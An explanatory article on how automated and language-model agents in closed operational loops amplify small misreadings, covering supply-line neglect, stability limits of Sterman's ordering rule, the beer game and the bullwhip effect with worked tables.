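# How automated agents in closed operational loops amplify small misreadings into large errors

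## Closed loops, delays and the beer game

In a closed loop, an agent's actions change the conditions that it later reads and acts on. Software that reorders stock, sets prices, adds servers to a busy website or assigns work to a team operates in such a loop. The agent usually corrects errors by comparing current conditions with a target and acting to close the gap. But if its actions take effect late, or if it misjudges the effects of its earlier actions, its corrections can cause a bigger disturbance than the original error. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in supply chains. Since 2025 they have also tested language-model agents for it. These are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as orders, and receives their results.

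### A shop that restocks itself

Suppose an AI agent orders the oat milk for a corner shop. Real shops already work roughly like this. According to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026), software from the startup Atomic automates 90% of purchasing for DashMart, a chain of stores owned by the delivery company DoorDash, and employees handle the exceptions the software flags.

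The cartons on the shelf are a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. Deliveries and sales are flows, and only flows change a stock. Sterman's (2015) survey of supply-chain dynamics, *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, compares this to a bathtub, where the water rises only if the tap runs faster than the drain.

The agent can change the stock only by ordering milk, which arrives later. The delay, written d, is the number of decision periods between an action and its visible effect; in supply chains it is known as the lead time. The supply line is everything the agent has ordered that has not yet arrived. If the shop sells 20 cartons a day and delivery takes three days, 60 cartons must always be on their way to keep the stock steady. Because d counts decisions rather than days, an agent that decides more often has a larger d. An agent that checked the shelf every hour, day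 and night, would have a d of 72 for the same three-day delivery.

The target is now 100 cartons. Each evening the agent orders the usual 20, plus any shortfall on the shelf or minus any excess, and the order arrives on the third morning after. On one day only, a customer buys 20 extra cartons. The table shows two versions of the agent from that evening on. The first looks only at the shelf, while the second also counts the extra milk already on its way.

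| Evening | Shelf, agent ignores supply line | Its order | Shelf, agent counts supply line | Its order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 140 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 7 | 120 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 8 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| 15 | 180 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

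Both agents place the correct first order. The one that ignores the supply line then sees the same shortfall on two more evenings and orders the missing 20 cartons twice more. Its own corrections eventually keep the stock swinging between 60 and 180 cartons in an 11-day cycle that never dies out, even though customers have gone back to buying exactly 20 a day. In general, whether such a swing fades, persists or grows depends on the length of the delay and how much of the gap the agent tries to close at once.

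### The diner and the waiter

The standard illustration of the agent's mistake comes from *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working paper behind much of the later research. It starts with a person hammering a nail, who checks whether the nail sticks out, hits it if it does, and checks again. This rule works well because each blow shows its effect at once and the nail does not slide back out of the board.

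Sterman then applies the same rule to a diner in a restaurant. The diner checks whether he is hungry and, if so, orders dinner. When the waiter next passes, the diner is still hungry because no food has come, so he orders another dinner. He does this each time the waiter passes and stops only when the first plate arrives. By then the kitchen is cooking more dinners than he can eat.

The same rule applies to the nail and the restaurant, and only the delay differs, so the failure is easy to miss when designing or testing an agent. A rule that passes every test with instant feedback may fail when feedback is slow. In another of Sterman's examples, a computer user clicks a frozen page five times and discovers the problem when all five clicks go through.

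### Three misreadings and three bad outcomes

The diner forgets actions already under way. An agent in a closed loop can also misread the present state or mistake the effects of its own actions for outside demand, and these mistakes need different remedies.

The simplest misreading is of the present state. For example, a shop's records show twelve cartons when the shelf holds none, because a scanner missed a case or somebody stole it. Better measurement reduces these errors but can't eliminate them. Sterman notes in his survey that no instrument can measure a sales rate at an instant, only its average over some past hour or week, so the figure is a little old by the time anyone acts on it. Estimates of the delay itself can be much older. He cites Peter Senge (1980), who found that American firms' expectations of delivery times for plant and equipment lagged the actual times by 1.3 years.

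Sterman does not find it credible that individual managers forget what they have on order. He attributes the trouble in real markets to aggregation, where many competing firms order or build at the same time and none of them can see the total. A software agent can similarly miss open orders, even when they are recorded, if it never consults the database that holds them or if a second agent is ordering for the same shelf.

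In the last kind of misreading, an agent responds to a signal it caused itself. Suppose the milk agent also sets the price. It has too much milk, so it cuts the price, and sales jump. If it reads the jump as a rise in demand, it orders more, has too much milk again and cuts the price further. People make this mistake too. Most players of the beer game, described below, blame their troubles on wild swings in customer demand that never happened. A better forecast may not help, because a manager who ignores the supply line will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

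The shelf in the table shows oscillation, which is repeated overshooting and undershooting of a target. In a runaway, each pass through the loop enlarges the last change in the same direction. The milk agent's price cuts would keep growing this way until the price hit zero or somebody stepped in. Sterman's survey includes a human example from the days after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, when petrol ran short around New York. Long queues and news reports of them led more drivers to fill up early, which lengthened the queues. One man waited in a half-mile line in New Jersey with his tank three-quarters full.

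Overproduction is output or orders beyond what is needed, which remain because the agent cannot undo its actions. The milk agent can cut its order to zero, but it cannot place a negative order to remove 40 surplus cartons. Some buyers can cancel orders, and in extreme conditions cancellations exceed new orders, as Sterman notes of the American nuclear power industry in the 1970s. Cancelling still involves costs and paperwork.

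The same misreading can have different outcomes. Forgetting the supply line makes the stock of milk oscillate because customers keep drinking the surplus down, but in the restaurant it leads to cold dinners and no oscillation.

### From one loop to a chain

Jay Forrester, an engineer who had designed control systems for radar and guns during the Second World War, moved to MIT's new management school in 1956. There he met managers from General Electric who were puzzled that their household appliance plants sometimes needed three or four shifts, yet within a few years were dismissing half the workforce. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls that business cycles were the easy explanation but did not entirely convince him. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then worked out the effects of those policies week by week with a pencil and notebook,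 tracking inventories, employees and orders. He found that employment could become unstable even when incoming orders stayed constant.

In *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, Kleiner writes that the General Electric case began with a 10% rise in retail sales. Shops ordered more to refill their shelves, waited weeks, got nervous and ordered more again. Wholesalers and distributors did the same, and orders at the factory jumped by 51%. About six months later everything had arrived, the shops were full, and factory production eventually fell to 3% below its starting point. The pattern reminded Forrester of a heating system that keeps pumping out heat because the sensor still reports a cold room. He suggested removing one level of distributors, or reacting more slowly to surges in orders.

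Forrester published the theory in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958, in an article later reprinted in a collection as Forrester (2012), *Industrial Dynamics*, and then in a 1961 book with the same main title. Fransoo and Udenio (2021), in *The bullwhip effect*, credit him with first describing the mechanisms. The French economist Albert Aftalion, whom Sterman quotes in his survey, had already expressed the broader idea in the early 1900s, when he compared business cycles to a person who keeps throwing coal on a fire because the room is still cold.

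The growth of order variation from one stage of a supply chain to the next one upstream (away from the customer) is now called the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist becomes a large wave at the far end of a whip. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* traces the name to Procter & Gamble, whose executives noticed that babies used Pampers at a steady rate while distributors' orders varied widely, and the company's own orders for materials varied even more. The causes include delays, human error and some rational ordering habits.

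Researchers usually measure the effect with the bullwhip ratio:

bullwhip ratio = variance of the orders a stage places ÷ variance of the orders it receives

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio above 1 means that the stage amplifies variation, and a ratio below 1 means that the stage reduces it. Some studies divide standard deviations instead, including *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language-model agents as inventory managers. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a variance ratio of 4 is a standard deviation ratio of 2. A reader who compares the two directly will underestimate the amplification in the chain measured by standard deviations. Forrester's 10% and 51% are the sizes of two jumps, so they aren't directly comparable with either kind of ratio.

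*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) uses "bullwhip" in a newer sense. It studies an "agent-driven bullwhip", in which language-model agents order differently from one run to the next even though demand and starting conditions are the same. The ordinary bullwhip ratio does not measure this kind of unreliability.

### The rules of the beer game

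Much of the experimental evidence comes from one board game, the Beer Distribution Game. Sterman's survey attributes it to Forrester in the late 1950s, but Kleiner says Forrester's students made it in the early 1960s. The rules described here follow Sterman's 1987 paper.

The chain has four tiers, each run by one person: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, customers order beer from the retailer, who ships it from inventory and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor, and the distributor orders from the factory, which brews the beer. Passing orders up the chain and shipping beer down it both take time. Sterman gives the shortest wait between ordering and receiving beer as three weeks in one passage and four in another. The factory always waits three weeks. The others can wait longer if their supplier has run out and must itself wait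 for more beer.

Each case in inventory costs $0.50 a week. Each case of backlog, meaning an order a player has received but cannot yet fill, costs $1.00 a week. The team tries to keep the total cost for all four tiers as low as possible. In Sterman's sessions, every player put a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest total.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each inventory and 4 cases a week flowing through every stage. In week 5 customer demand rises without announcement to 8 cases a week and stays there. This is the only disturbance in the game. The organisers tell players that the game will last 50 weeks but stop it after about 36, so that nobody runs down stock as the end approaches.

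Players may not talk to each other. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and everyone else sees only the orders of the next tier down, a week late. On the physical board, players can also see the other inventories, so the human players had slightly more information than the rules intend. The game has no price changes, bulk discounts, capacity limits, breakdowns or rival buyers, so the usual rational reasons for a company to order erratically can't explain the results.

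Researchers now give language-model agents the beer game, sometimes under different rules. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for AI agents, runs the game for 25 weeks and quadruples demand from 100 to 400 units in week 2. Orders take one week to travel and shipments take two, and fixed formulas run the tiers that the tested agent does not control. Demand only doubles in Sterman's version, so scores from the two are hard to compare.

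### Why the question now concerns AI agents

Gieger and Metzger (2026) write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that detecting a problem, deciding and acting once took days but can now take minutes when automated. The goods still travel by truck and ship. Gieger and Metzger also warn that organisations using similar data and optimisation logic could amplify demand for the same suppliers. Metzger works for the business-software company SAP.

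The evidence on how serious this is comes from mathematical models, experiments and real operations. For agents that follow a fixed rule, the models give exact conditions under which a loop settles or a chain amplifies a disturbance. Experiments with people show which rules humans follow when effects are delayed. Newer experiments put language-model agents in the same roles or have them work from their own earlier outputs. Company records, automated stock systems, incidents and field trials supply data from practice, where nobody controls the disturbance. Researchers have also tested remedies that change what an agent knows or how it decides, or that limit how much it may do at once and how often.

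## When one loop oscillates or runs away, in theory

When an agent follows a fixed rule, the delay and two numbers that describe the agent determine whether its swings fade or grow.

### Sterman's ordering rule

To describe how people manage a stock, Sterman proposed this rule in 1987:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line), but never less than zero

The agent starts with the amount it expects customers to take, which keeps the stock steady, and then adjusts for any gap from its target. The adjustment fraction, α, is the share of the gap it tries to close in one decision. The supply-line weight, β, is the share of the supply line it takes into account. It ranges from 1, where the agent counts everything on order, to 0, where it ignores an order until the goods arrive, as the diner does. The target is the stock the agent wants plus β times the supply line it wants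 (60 cartons for the corner shop).

The rule describes some software as well as people. *Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"* (Warburton, Disney and colleagues, 2004) treats it as identical to a production-control rule that one company used for more than 6,000 products. Commercial planning packages include variants of the rule.

To isolate the agent's own contribution, suppose that demand is constant and the agent forecasts it correctly. Let s be the stock's deviation from target, so that s = −100 is a shortage of 100 units. The loop is stable if every disturbance eventually dies out. We can leave forecasts out here because, as Warburton and colleagues point out, the forecasting method doesn't affect whether the loop is stable. This holds only while the agent's actions don't change demand.

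The formulas are simplest if d starts from zero, so that d = 0 means the agent sees the effect of an order at its next decision. The corner shop then has d = 2, because milk ordered one evening is on the shelf three evenings later.

### An agent that ignores its supply line

With β = 0, the agent orders an extra α × 100 units for a shortage of 100, and that correction reaches the shelf d periods late. The deviation therefore follows

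s(t+1) = s(t) − α·s(t−d)

Each new deviation is the last one minus α times the deviation d steps before that. The loop is stable only if α is between 0 and 2·sin(π/(2(2d+1))). *Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) credits this bound to Levin and May, who published it in a biology journal in 1976. *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* (Matsunaga, 1999) states it in an equivalent form and proves a more general version.

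The bound comes from looking for solutions in which the deviation is multiplied by the same number z every period. These solutions satisfy z^(d+1) − z^d + α = 0. Some are complex numbers, which describe a deviation that swings as it grows or shrinks, and the loop is stable if every z has a size below 1. As α rises from zero, the first z to reach size 1 does so at an angle of π/(2d+1), which corresponds to a swing that repeats every 4d + 2 periods. At that point α equals the distance between z and 1. Both lie on a circle of radius 1, so the distance is twice the sine of half the angle between them, which gives a bound of 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

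| Delay d | Swings die out if α is below | No overshoot up to α = | Cycle length at the limit, in periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.105 | 14 |
| 24 | 0.064 | 0.015 | 98 |

The table has a third column because a stable loop can still overshoot and oscillate. Just under the stability limit, the stock swings for a very long time before it settles. To close a gap without overshooting, an agent with β = 0 must keep α at or below d^d/(d+1)^(d+1). For a delay of three periods, that means closing only about a tenth of the gap at a time.

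Trying to correct an error faster therefore makes the oscillation worse. In a tutorial model of a manufacturer that comes with the simulation package Vensim, halving the time the company takes to correct its inventory, from two months to one, makes production swing further and faster.

### The same shortage with and without the supply line

In this example, d = 3 and α = 0.5, slightly above the limit of 0.445. Customers buy 100 units a period. At period 0, a spoiled delivery leaves the stock 100 units short. The results below, rounded to whole units, compare an agent that ignores its supply line with one that counts all of it.

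| Period | Stock against target, β = 0 | Order | Stock against target, β = 1 | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −100 | 150 | −100 | 150 |
| 1 | −100 | 150 | −100 | 125 |
| 2 | −100 | 150 | −100 | 113 |
| 3 | −100 | 150 | −100 | 106 |
| 4 | −50 | 125 | −50 | 103 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | −25 | 102 |
| 6 | +50 | 75 | −13 | 101 |
| 7 | +100 | 50 | −6 | 100 |
| 8 | +125 | 38 | −3 | 100 |
| 15 | −150 | 175 | 0 | 100 |
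| 22 | +178 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| 29 | −209 | 205 | 0 | 100 |

By period 5 the first agent's stock is exactly on target and its order is correct. But it has already ordered 225 extra units to cover a shortfall of 100, and the last 125 have yet to arrive. From then on each swing is nearly a fifth larger than the one before, and a full cycle takes about 14 periods, as the formula predicts.

The second agent also waits until period 4 for any improvement, since nothing it does can speed up the delivery. What it does differently is to treat an order as part of the solution from the moment it places it. Let p be the deviation of stock and supply line together. A new order raises p at once, and a delivery leaves p unchanged, because it only moves goods from the supply line to the shelf. So

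p(t+1) = p(t) − α·p(t) = (1 − α)·p(t)

and the delay has dropped out. The extra orders are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, which add up to 100. This loop is stable for any α below 2, however long the delay, although above 1 the agent overshoots and has to correct back.

When α = β = 1, the agent makes up the full shortfall in stock plus supply line every period, which practitioners call an order-up-to rule. Sterman found by simulation that these values would have minimized his beer-game teams' costs.

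### Counting part of the supply line, or miscounting it

Most real agents probably fall between the two extremes; Sterman's players averaged a β of 0.34. In general, each period's extra order equals (1 − αβ) times the previous one, minus α(1 − β) times the one d periods before that. Kipnis and Komissarova cite a result by Cohn that a loop of this form is stable at any delay if the absolute values of the two multipliers add to less than 1. For Sterman's rule, this condition holds when α is below 2 and β is above one half. Warburton and colleagues find the same threshold of one half for β when an agent adjusts its orders continuously.

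Long delays can destabilize an agent that counts less than half of its supply line, but counting even part of it helps considerably. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) gives the exact stability boundary for this kind of equation, which it uses to model groups of language-model agents with a slow fact-checker. At d = 3, an agent that counts a third of its supply line remains stable with an α of up to about 0.85, compared with 0.445 for one that counts none of it.

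An agent can also miscount its supply line. Some systems estimate it by adding up the orders placed within an assumed delivery time, instead of looking up open orders. *Stability analysis of constrained inventory systems with transportation delay* (Wang, Disney and Wang, 2012) shows that the order-up-to rule, which is stable when the assumed delay is correct, oscillates if the assumed delay is two periods and the true one is one, or the reverse. The paper also describes a company that paid bonuses for shorter supplier delivery times, based on figures in its planning software. Employees changed the figures without changing any deliveries. The same software scheduled production, and production and inventory were swinging wildly, which Wang and colleagues attribute at least partly to the false delays.

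An agent that reads its actual open orders avoids this instability even if it assumes the wrong delay. It may settle at the wrong stock level, but that is a much milder fault. This is a fairly strong reason to connect a software agent to the order database instead of having it infer what is on the way.

### Why acting more often can do harm

Suppose an order arrives exactly one day after the agent places it, just after that day's stock check. If an agent with β = 0 decides daily, d is 1 and the loop is stable for any α below 1. If it decides hourly, d is 24 and the limit on α falls to about 0.064, because the agent makes roughly the same correction 24 times before the first one shows up in the stock. An agent with α = 0.5 therefore settles down when it runs daily but is nearly eight times over the limit when it runs hourly.

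The loop's stability depends on how much correction the agent sets in motion during one delay, rather than on how often it acts. Twenty-four hourly corrections of 0.064 add up to about one and a half times the gap per day, which is more than the daily agent can safely attempt. In the continuous version that Warburton and colleagues analyse, the delay multiplied by the correction rate must stay below π/2, or about 1.57, if the agent ignores its supply line. Speeding up the agent without changing α can therefore destabilise the loop. An engineer can avoid this by cutting α in proportion, or by having the agent count its supply line, in which case the limit stays at 2 however often it acts.

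A longer wait has the same effect as more frequent decisions. If requiring a human to approve each order raises d from 1 to 2, the limit drops from 1 to 0.618.

### Loops that feed themselves

In all of these cases the agent corrects in the right direction at the wrong time. In a reinforcing loop, its corrections instead add to the error on each pass. The outcome then depends on the gain, the factor by which one pass multiplies a disturbance.

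In the milk agent's price-cutting loop, if each surplus carton leads to 1.2 surplus cartons on the next pass, a surplus of 10 grows to 12, then 14.4, and reaches about 62 after ten passes. If each leads to only 0.8, the surplus shrinks to about 1 over the same ten passes. This ratio is the loop's gain, and the loop runs away when the gain is above 1 but not when it is below 1. Two booksellers' pricing programs once got into a runaway loop because each set its price for the same book based on the other's.

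Even when the gain is below 1, error accumulates if the original mistake recurs. With a gain of 0.8, misreading by 10 cartons on every pass builds up to a standing error of 50 cartons. With a gain of 0.95, it builds up to 200. An agent may therefore look stable in testing and still turn a small bias into a large error.

When a loop runs away, the error grows once per pass, so a slower loop gives people more time to notice it. Delay doesn't cause the growth, and making the agent faster only makes the runaway happen sooner.

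Sterman's rule can also produce a runaway if β is negative, meaning that the agent orders more when it already has more on order. In one case simulated by Wang and colleagues, the agent adds 0.8 units to its order for every unit already on the way and barely responds to the stock itself. With a delay of one period, only the last order is on the way, so the added amount shrinks each period. With a delay of two periods, the last two orders are on the way, so the agent adds 0.8 of each to its next order, and its orders grow without limit.

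### What limits do to a growing swing

The linear formulas assume that an agent can order a negative amount, that is, send goods back, but the corner shop's milk agent can't. The version that ignores its supply line closes the whole gap each evening, so α = 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.618 for d = 2. If it could return cartons, its swings would grow. The shelf would fall to 20 cartons on evening 10 and rise to 240 on evening 14, and by evening 19 the shop would owe its customers 180. Because the agent can't order less than zero, the shelf instead swings endlessly between 60 and 180 cartons.

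Wang and colleagues find this pattern across the whole range of settings they study. Forbidding negative orders does not change which values of α and β are stable. In the unstable cases, it stops the oscillations from growing, but they never die out. Sometimes they repeat exactly, and sometimes they are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different path. With α = 0.8 and β = 0, for instance, a stock settles when the delay is one period but oscillates indefinitely when it is two. Bounded oscillations can still be expensive. Wang and colleagues cite Mosekilde and Larsen (1988), who found that a constrained system could cost 500 times as much to run as its linear counterpart.

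A floor at zero doesn't limit a runaway upwards. That takes a ceiling, such as a budget or a factory's capacity, and an agent in a reinforcing loop may then stay at the ceiling. Capacity limits can also make an ordinary oscillation worse, because a supplier working at full capacity delivers late, and a longer delay lowers the α that the loop can tolerate.

In the restaurant case, nothing drains the surplus. Suppose the agent with α = 0.5 and d = 3 has to fill a one-off need for 100 units. It orders 50 units four times, then 25, and stops once it has the 100 units. The remaining 125 units arrive anyway and stay, whereas the agent that counts its supply line orders only 100 in total. The rule and the numbers are the same as in the table, but here there is no oscillation to warn anyone.

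Sometimes the limit is on the quantity the agent controls rather than on its actions. An error count, for example, can't go below zero. Itkin shows that such a count can still oscillate if new errors keep arriving. If none arrive, it falls to zero and stays there. In a small example where one new error arrives each period and corrections respond a period late, the count runs 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and repeats forever.

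### Where the fixed rule stops applying

The exact limits hold for a constant delay, a constant target and an agent that never changes its rule, but real loops break all three conditions. In the beer game, the wait grows when a supplier runs out. Deliveries may also arrive over several periods instead of all at once, and Riddalls and Bennett (2000) report in *The Stability of Supply Chains* that the two kinds of delay can lead to diametrically different behaviour. A manager who has just run out of stock may raise the target, which adds a reinforcing loop to the correcting one. An agent that learns might notice the swings and lower its α, or it might learn from each shortage to order more.

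Language-model agents depart even further from the fixed rule. Nobody sets an α or β for them, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* notes that they can act differently in different runs even when the state is the same. Their behaviour in a loop also depends on the harness, the software that decides what the model sees and when. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the same model becomes a different controller in a different harness. If so, a measured α would describe the model and harness together, and changing the harness could change α. The delay is not constant either. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats the model's response time as a delay in the loop and its timeouts as missing signals, and adds that software often calls the model at irregular intervals.

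Still, the formula can predict what happens when a language model is forced to follow the rule. Itkin had groups of agents estimate quantities of the kind found in a numerical quiz. In each round, outside code gave every agent a suggested value, its current estimate minus half of its error (α = 0.5), and the prompt told the agents to follow the suggestions and each other. When the code used the current error, the limit on α was 2, and the estimates swung clearly past the truth in both directions in 0 to 4% of runs, depending on the model. When it used the error from five rounds earlier, the limit fell to 0.285, and the estimates swung this way in 58 to 100% of runs. Itkin tested six models, with 24 runs per model in each condition.

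That experiment is weak evidence of what the agents would do by themselves, because the code calculated every correction. Itkin also ran a freer test with 400 factual questions, in which a second copy of the model checked the agents' answers against evidence, either immediately or after a delay of five rounds. It remained unclear whether the delay made errors fluctuate more or less, mostly because the agents so often declined to answer.

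## How variation grows along a chain of loops, in theory

An agent that closes the whole gap every period and counts everything on order settles after a disturbance, however long its delay, but its orders can still vary more than the orders it receives. If its supplier is another agent of the same kind, that agent receives the larger swings as demand and enlarges them again. A chain can therefore amplify a disturbance even though every loop in it is stable.

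Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, explain why sensible agents do this. They start with a retailer under four ideal conditions: past sales play no part in its forecasts, its supplier never runs out and always delivers in the same time, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. The retailer's best policy is an order-up-to rule with a fixed target. Each order equals the last period's sales, so the bullwhip ratio is exactly 1. They then drop the conditions one at a time, and in each case an agent that minimizes its own costs orders more variably than it sells.

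Sterman blamed the swings in the beer game on players who neglect their supply line. Lee and colleagues agree that this happens but suggest that players may also be responding reasonably to demand they know little about. If uncertainty about demand were the whole explanation, the swings should disappear once players know the demand pattern. A company deploying agents could solve much of the problem with a better agent if Sterman is right. If Lee and colleagues are right, a better agent in the same position would still amplify variation, so the company would need to change the information, prices and ordering terms around it.

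### Forecasts that follow recent orders

When sales jump, an agent that expects some of the increase to last orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra to reach a higher stock target. The longer deliveries take, the more future sales the target has to cover, and the larger the extra order.

In the model that Lee and colleagues use, part of any deviation from average sales carries over to the next period. If half carries over and d = 3 (counting from zero, as before), the cost-minimizing orders have 2.8 times the variance of sales. Even with d = 0, they have 1.75 times the variance. The agent placing these orders knows exactly how demand behaves, so the variance grows even though the agent misreads nothing.

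Real agents have to estimate demand. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, study an agent that averages demand over the last p periods and sets its target at L times that average. Here L is d + 1, the number of periods of demand that the target must cover. Suppose demand varies randomly around a constant mean, so that one period's demand reveals nothing about the next. One extra unit of demand raises the average by 1/p and the target by L/p, so the agent orders 1 + L/p extra units. After p periods the extra unit drops out of the average, the target falls back and the agent orders L/p fewer units. Each order therefore depends on two independent demands, whose contributions to the variance add up:

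bullwhip ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 4 and p = 5, the agent responds to one extra unit sold by ordering 1.8 more units now and 0.8 fewer five periods later, and the ratio is 3.88. Averaging over 20 periods instead of five lowers the ratio to 1.48. The formula is exact for this simple target. If the agent also adjusts a safety stock to its recent forecast errors, the formula gives a lower bound.

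All of this amplification comes from a misreading, because mean demand never changed. An agent that kept its target fixed would have had a ratio of 1, but it would also have missed any real change in demand, so giving up forecasts is not recommended.

The ratio depends only on L/p, so an agent that decides more often must average more readings to keep the ratio down. If delivery takes three days, L is 4 for an agent that orders daily and 73 for one that orders hourly, around the clock. If the hourly agent averages its last five readings, the ratio is about 457. If it averages its last 120 readings, which cover the same five days as five daily readings, the ratio is about 3.

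Amplification also depends on the forecasting method. A companion book chapter by Chen and colleagues shows that exponential smoothing, which gives recent periods more weight, amplifies more than a simple average of equal accuracy. For L = 4 and p = 5, the ratio is 5.8 with exponential smoothing and 3.88 with the simple average. The chapter also shows that when demand has no trend, an agent that looks for one orders more variably than an agent that doesn't. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes a 2014 result that order-up-to rules always amplify if they use Holt's method, a common way of extrapolating trends, but not always if they use a damped trend, which flattens out over time.

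In a chain where each tier sees only the orders from the tier below, the overall variance ratio is at least the product of the ratios at each tier. With four tiers, L = 4 and p = 5, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 227 times that of customer demand. If every tier forecasts from customer demand instead, the formula uses the sum of the delays, and the ratio is about 28. Sharing the demand data removes most of the amplification in this model, but the factory's orders still vary much more than customer demand.

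### Agents that order at the same time

A delivery charge or a minimum order gives an agent a reason to combine its needs into larger, less frequent orders, which is called order batching. AI agents may also batch orders because every run of a model costs money, which can lead an operator to start the agent once a night instead of after every sale.

Lee and colleagues consider N agents that buy from one supplier. Each agent orders every R periods and asks for exactly what it has sold since its last order. Its sales in one period have mean m and variance σ², independent of the other agents' sales. Let n be the number of agents that order in a given period. Their combined order covers R periods of sales for each of them, so for a given n it has mean nRm and variance nRσ². On average n is N/R. The total variance is the average of the variance for a given n, plus the variance that comes from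 changes in n:

variance of total orders = Nσ² + R²m² × variance of n

The Nσ² term comes from variation in customer demand, and the rest comes from the timing of orders. If each agent orders at a random time, n has variance N(R−1)/R². If all of them order together, n is N in one period out of R and zero otherwise, so its variance is N²(R−1)/R². If they spread their orders evenly, n never changes. The table shows the results for ten agents that each order every five days and have daily sales averaging 20 units, with a standard deviation of 5.

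| Timing of orders | Variance of total orders | With N = 10, R = 5, m = 20, σ = 5 | Bullwhip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly staggered | Nσ² | 250 | 1 |
| Random | Nσ² + m²N(R−1) | 16,250 | 65 |
| All together | Nσ² + m²N²(R−1) | 160,250 | 641 |

When all ten agents order together, the supplier receives about 1,000 units on one day and nothing on the next four, although customers buy about 200 units every day. The ratio stays at 65 for any number of agents if their timing is random, but it grows with the number of agents if they share a schedule, and would reach 6,401 with 100 agents.

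Planning software had already produced this pattern by 1997. Many assembly plants ran it monthly and sent out their orders at almost the same time. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers that received more than 70% of a month's orders in the last week. A vendor that starts all its customers' AI agents at midnight could recreate the pattern, even if every agent orders the right amount.

Perfect staggering also requires N to be a multiple of R. With 12 agents and a five-day cycle, two days get three orders each and the other three days get two each. The variance is then 2,700, or nine times that of sales, which is still far lower than with random timing.

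These ratios compare single days. Over a five-day cycle, the orders the supplier receives add up to five days of sales, so there is no amplification. A supplier that plans by the week can ignore the spikes, but an upstream agent that updates its forecast after every day's orders will mistake them for demand. In that case, batching causes the forecasting problem one tier further up.

Some agents order when stock falls to a trigger level instead of on fixed days. Chen and colleagues' chapter cites Caplin's (1985) proof that this rule also amplifies variation, and that the variance of orders rises in proportion to the order size.

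### Discounts and shortages

A changing price gives an agent a reason to buy early. In the version that Lee and colleagues analyse, the supplier's price switches at random between a low and a high level. The best policy has two stock targets, a large one for the low price and a small one for the high price. In their illustration, the targets are 100 and 30 units. If customers buy exactly 20 units every period, the agent orders 90 when a discount arrives, then nothing for three periods, then 10, then 20 a period until the next discount. Because demand is constant here, all of the variation in orders comes from the price.

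The price in their model doesn't respond to orders. If the supplier also used an agent to set prices, that agent might see three periods without orders, conclude that demand is weak and offer another discount. The two agents would then form a closed loop, with the pricing agent responding to a slump its own discount had caused.

Shortages lead agents to inflate their orders, at least when the supplier shares out scarce goods in proportion to what each buyer orders. Suppose two agents need 60 units each and the supplier has 100. If both order 60, each gets 50. If the first orders 90 and the second orders 60, the first gets the 60 it needs and the second gets 40. The second agent has the same incentive to inflate its order, and if both order 90, each gets 50 again. The supplier now has orders for 180 units, although the agents need only 120. If it expands to fill those orders, it will have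 more capacity than the agents need.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the buyers don't know how much the supplier will produce. Each buyer orders more than it would if supply were certain to be sufficient. The buyers still limit their orders, because if there turns out to be enough, they have to take everything they ordered. Free returns and easy cancellation remove that restraint. A software agent that can reserve computing capacity and release it at no charge therefore has little reason not to reserve more than it needs.

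Buyers inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage, so the inflation enlarges upswings in demand but not downswings. This can start without a real shortage, because an agent whose sales have risen may assume that its competitors have seen the same rise and are about to place large orders. In a longer chain, retailers may inflate their orders because they expect the wholesaler to run short, while the wholesaler inflates its own orders to the factory for the same reason.

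### When every loop is stable but the chain amplifies

*Some Properties of Decentralized Supply Chains* (Ouyang and Daganzo, 2005) examines chains in which every loop is stable. In one example, each tier sets its order-up-to target to the sum of the last two orders it received. Suppose customers buy 10 extra units in period 0 and then return to normal. The table shows how each tier's orders differ from their usual level, assuming this level is high enough that no order falls below zero.

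| Tier | Changes in orders, two periods apart | Periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | +20, −10 | 1 and 3 |
| Wholesaler | +40, −40, +10 | 2 to 6 |
| Distributor | +80, −120, +60, −10 | 3 to 9 |
| Factory | +160, −320, +240, −80, +10 | 4 to 12 |

The changes at each tier add up to the 10 units that customers bought, and after period 12 every agent orders its usual amount again. The factory still has to raise its orders by 160 units and then cut them by 320 because of one sale of 10, even though none of these loops oscillates indefinitely or grows without limit. Adding more tiers would make the swings larger, but they would still end.

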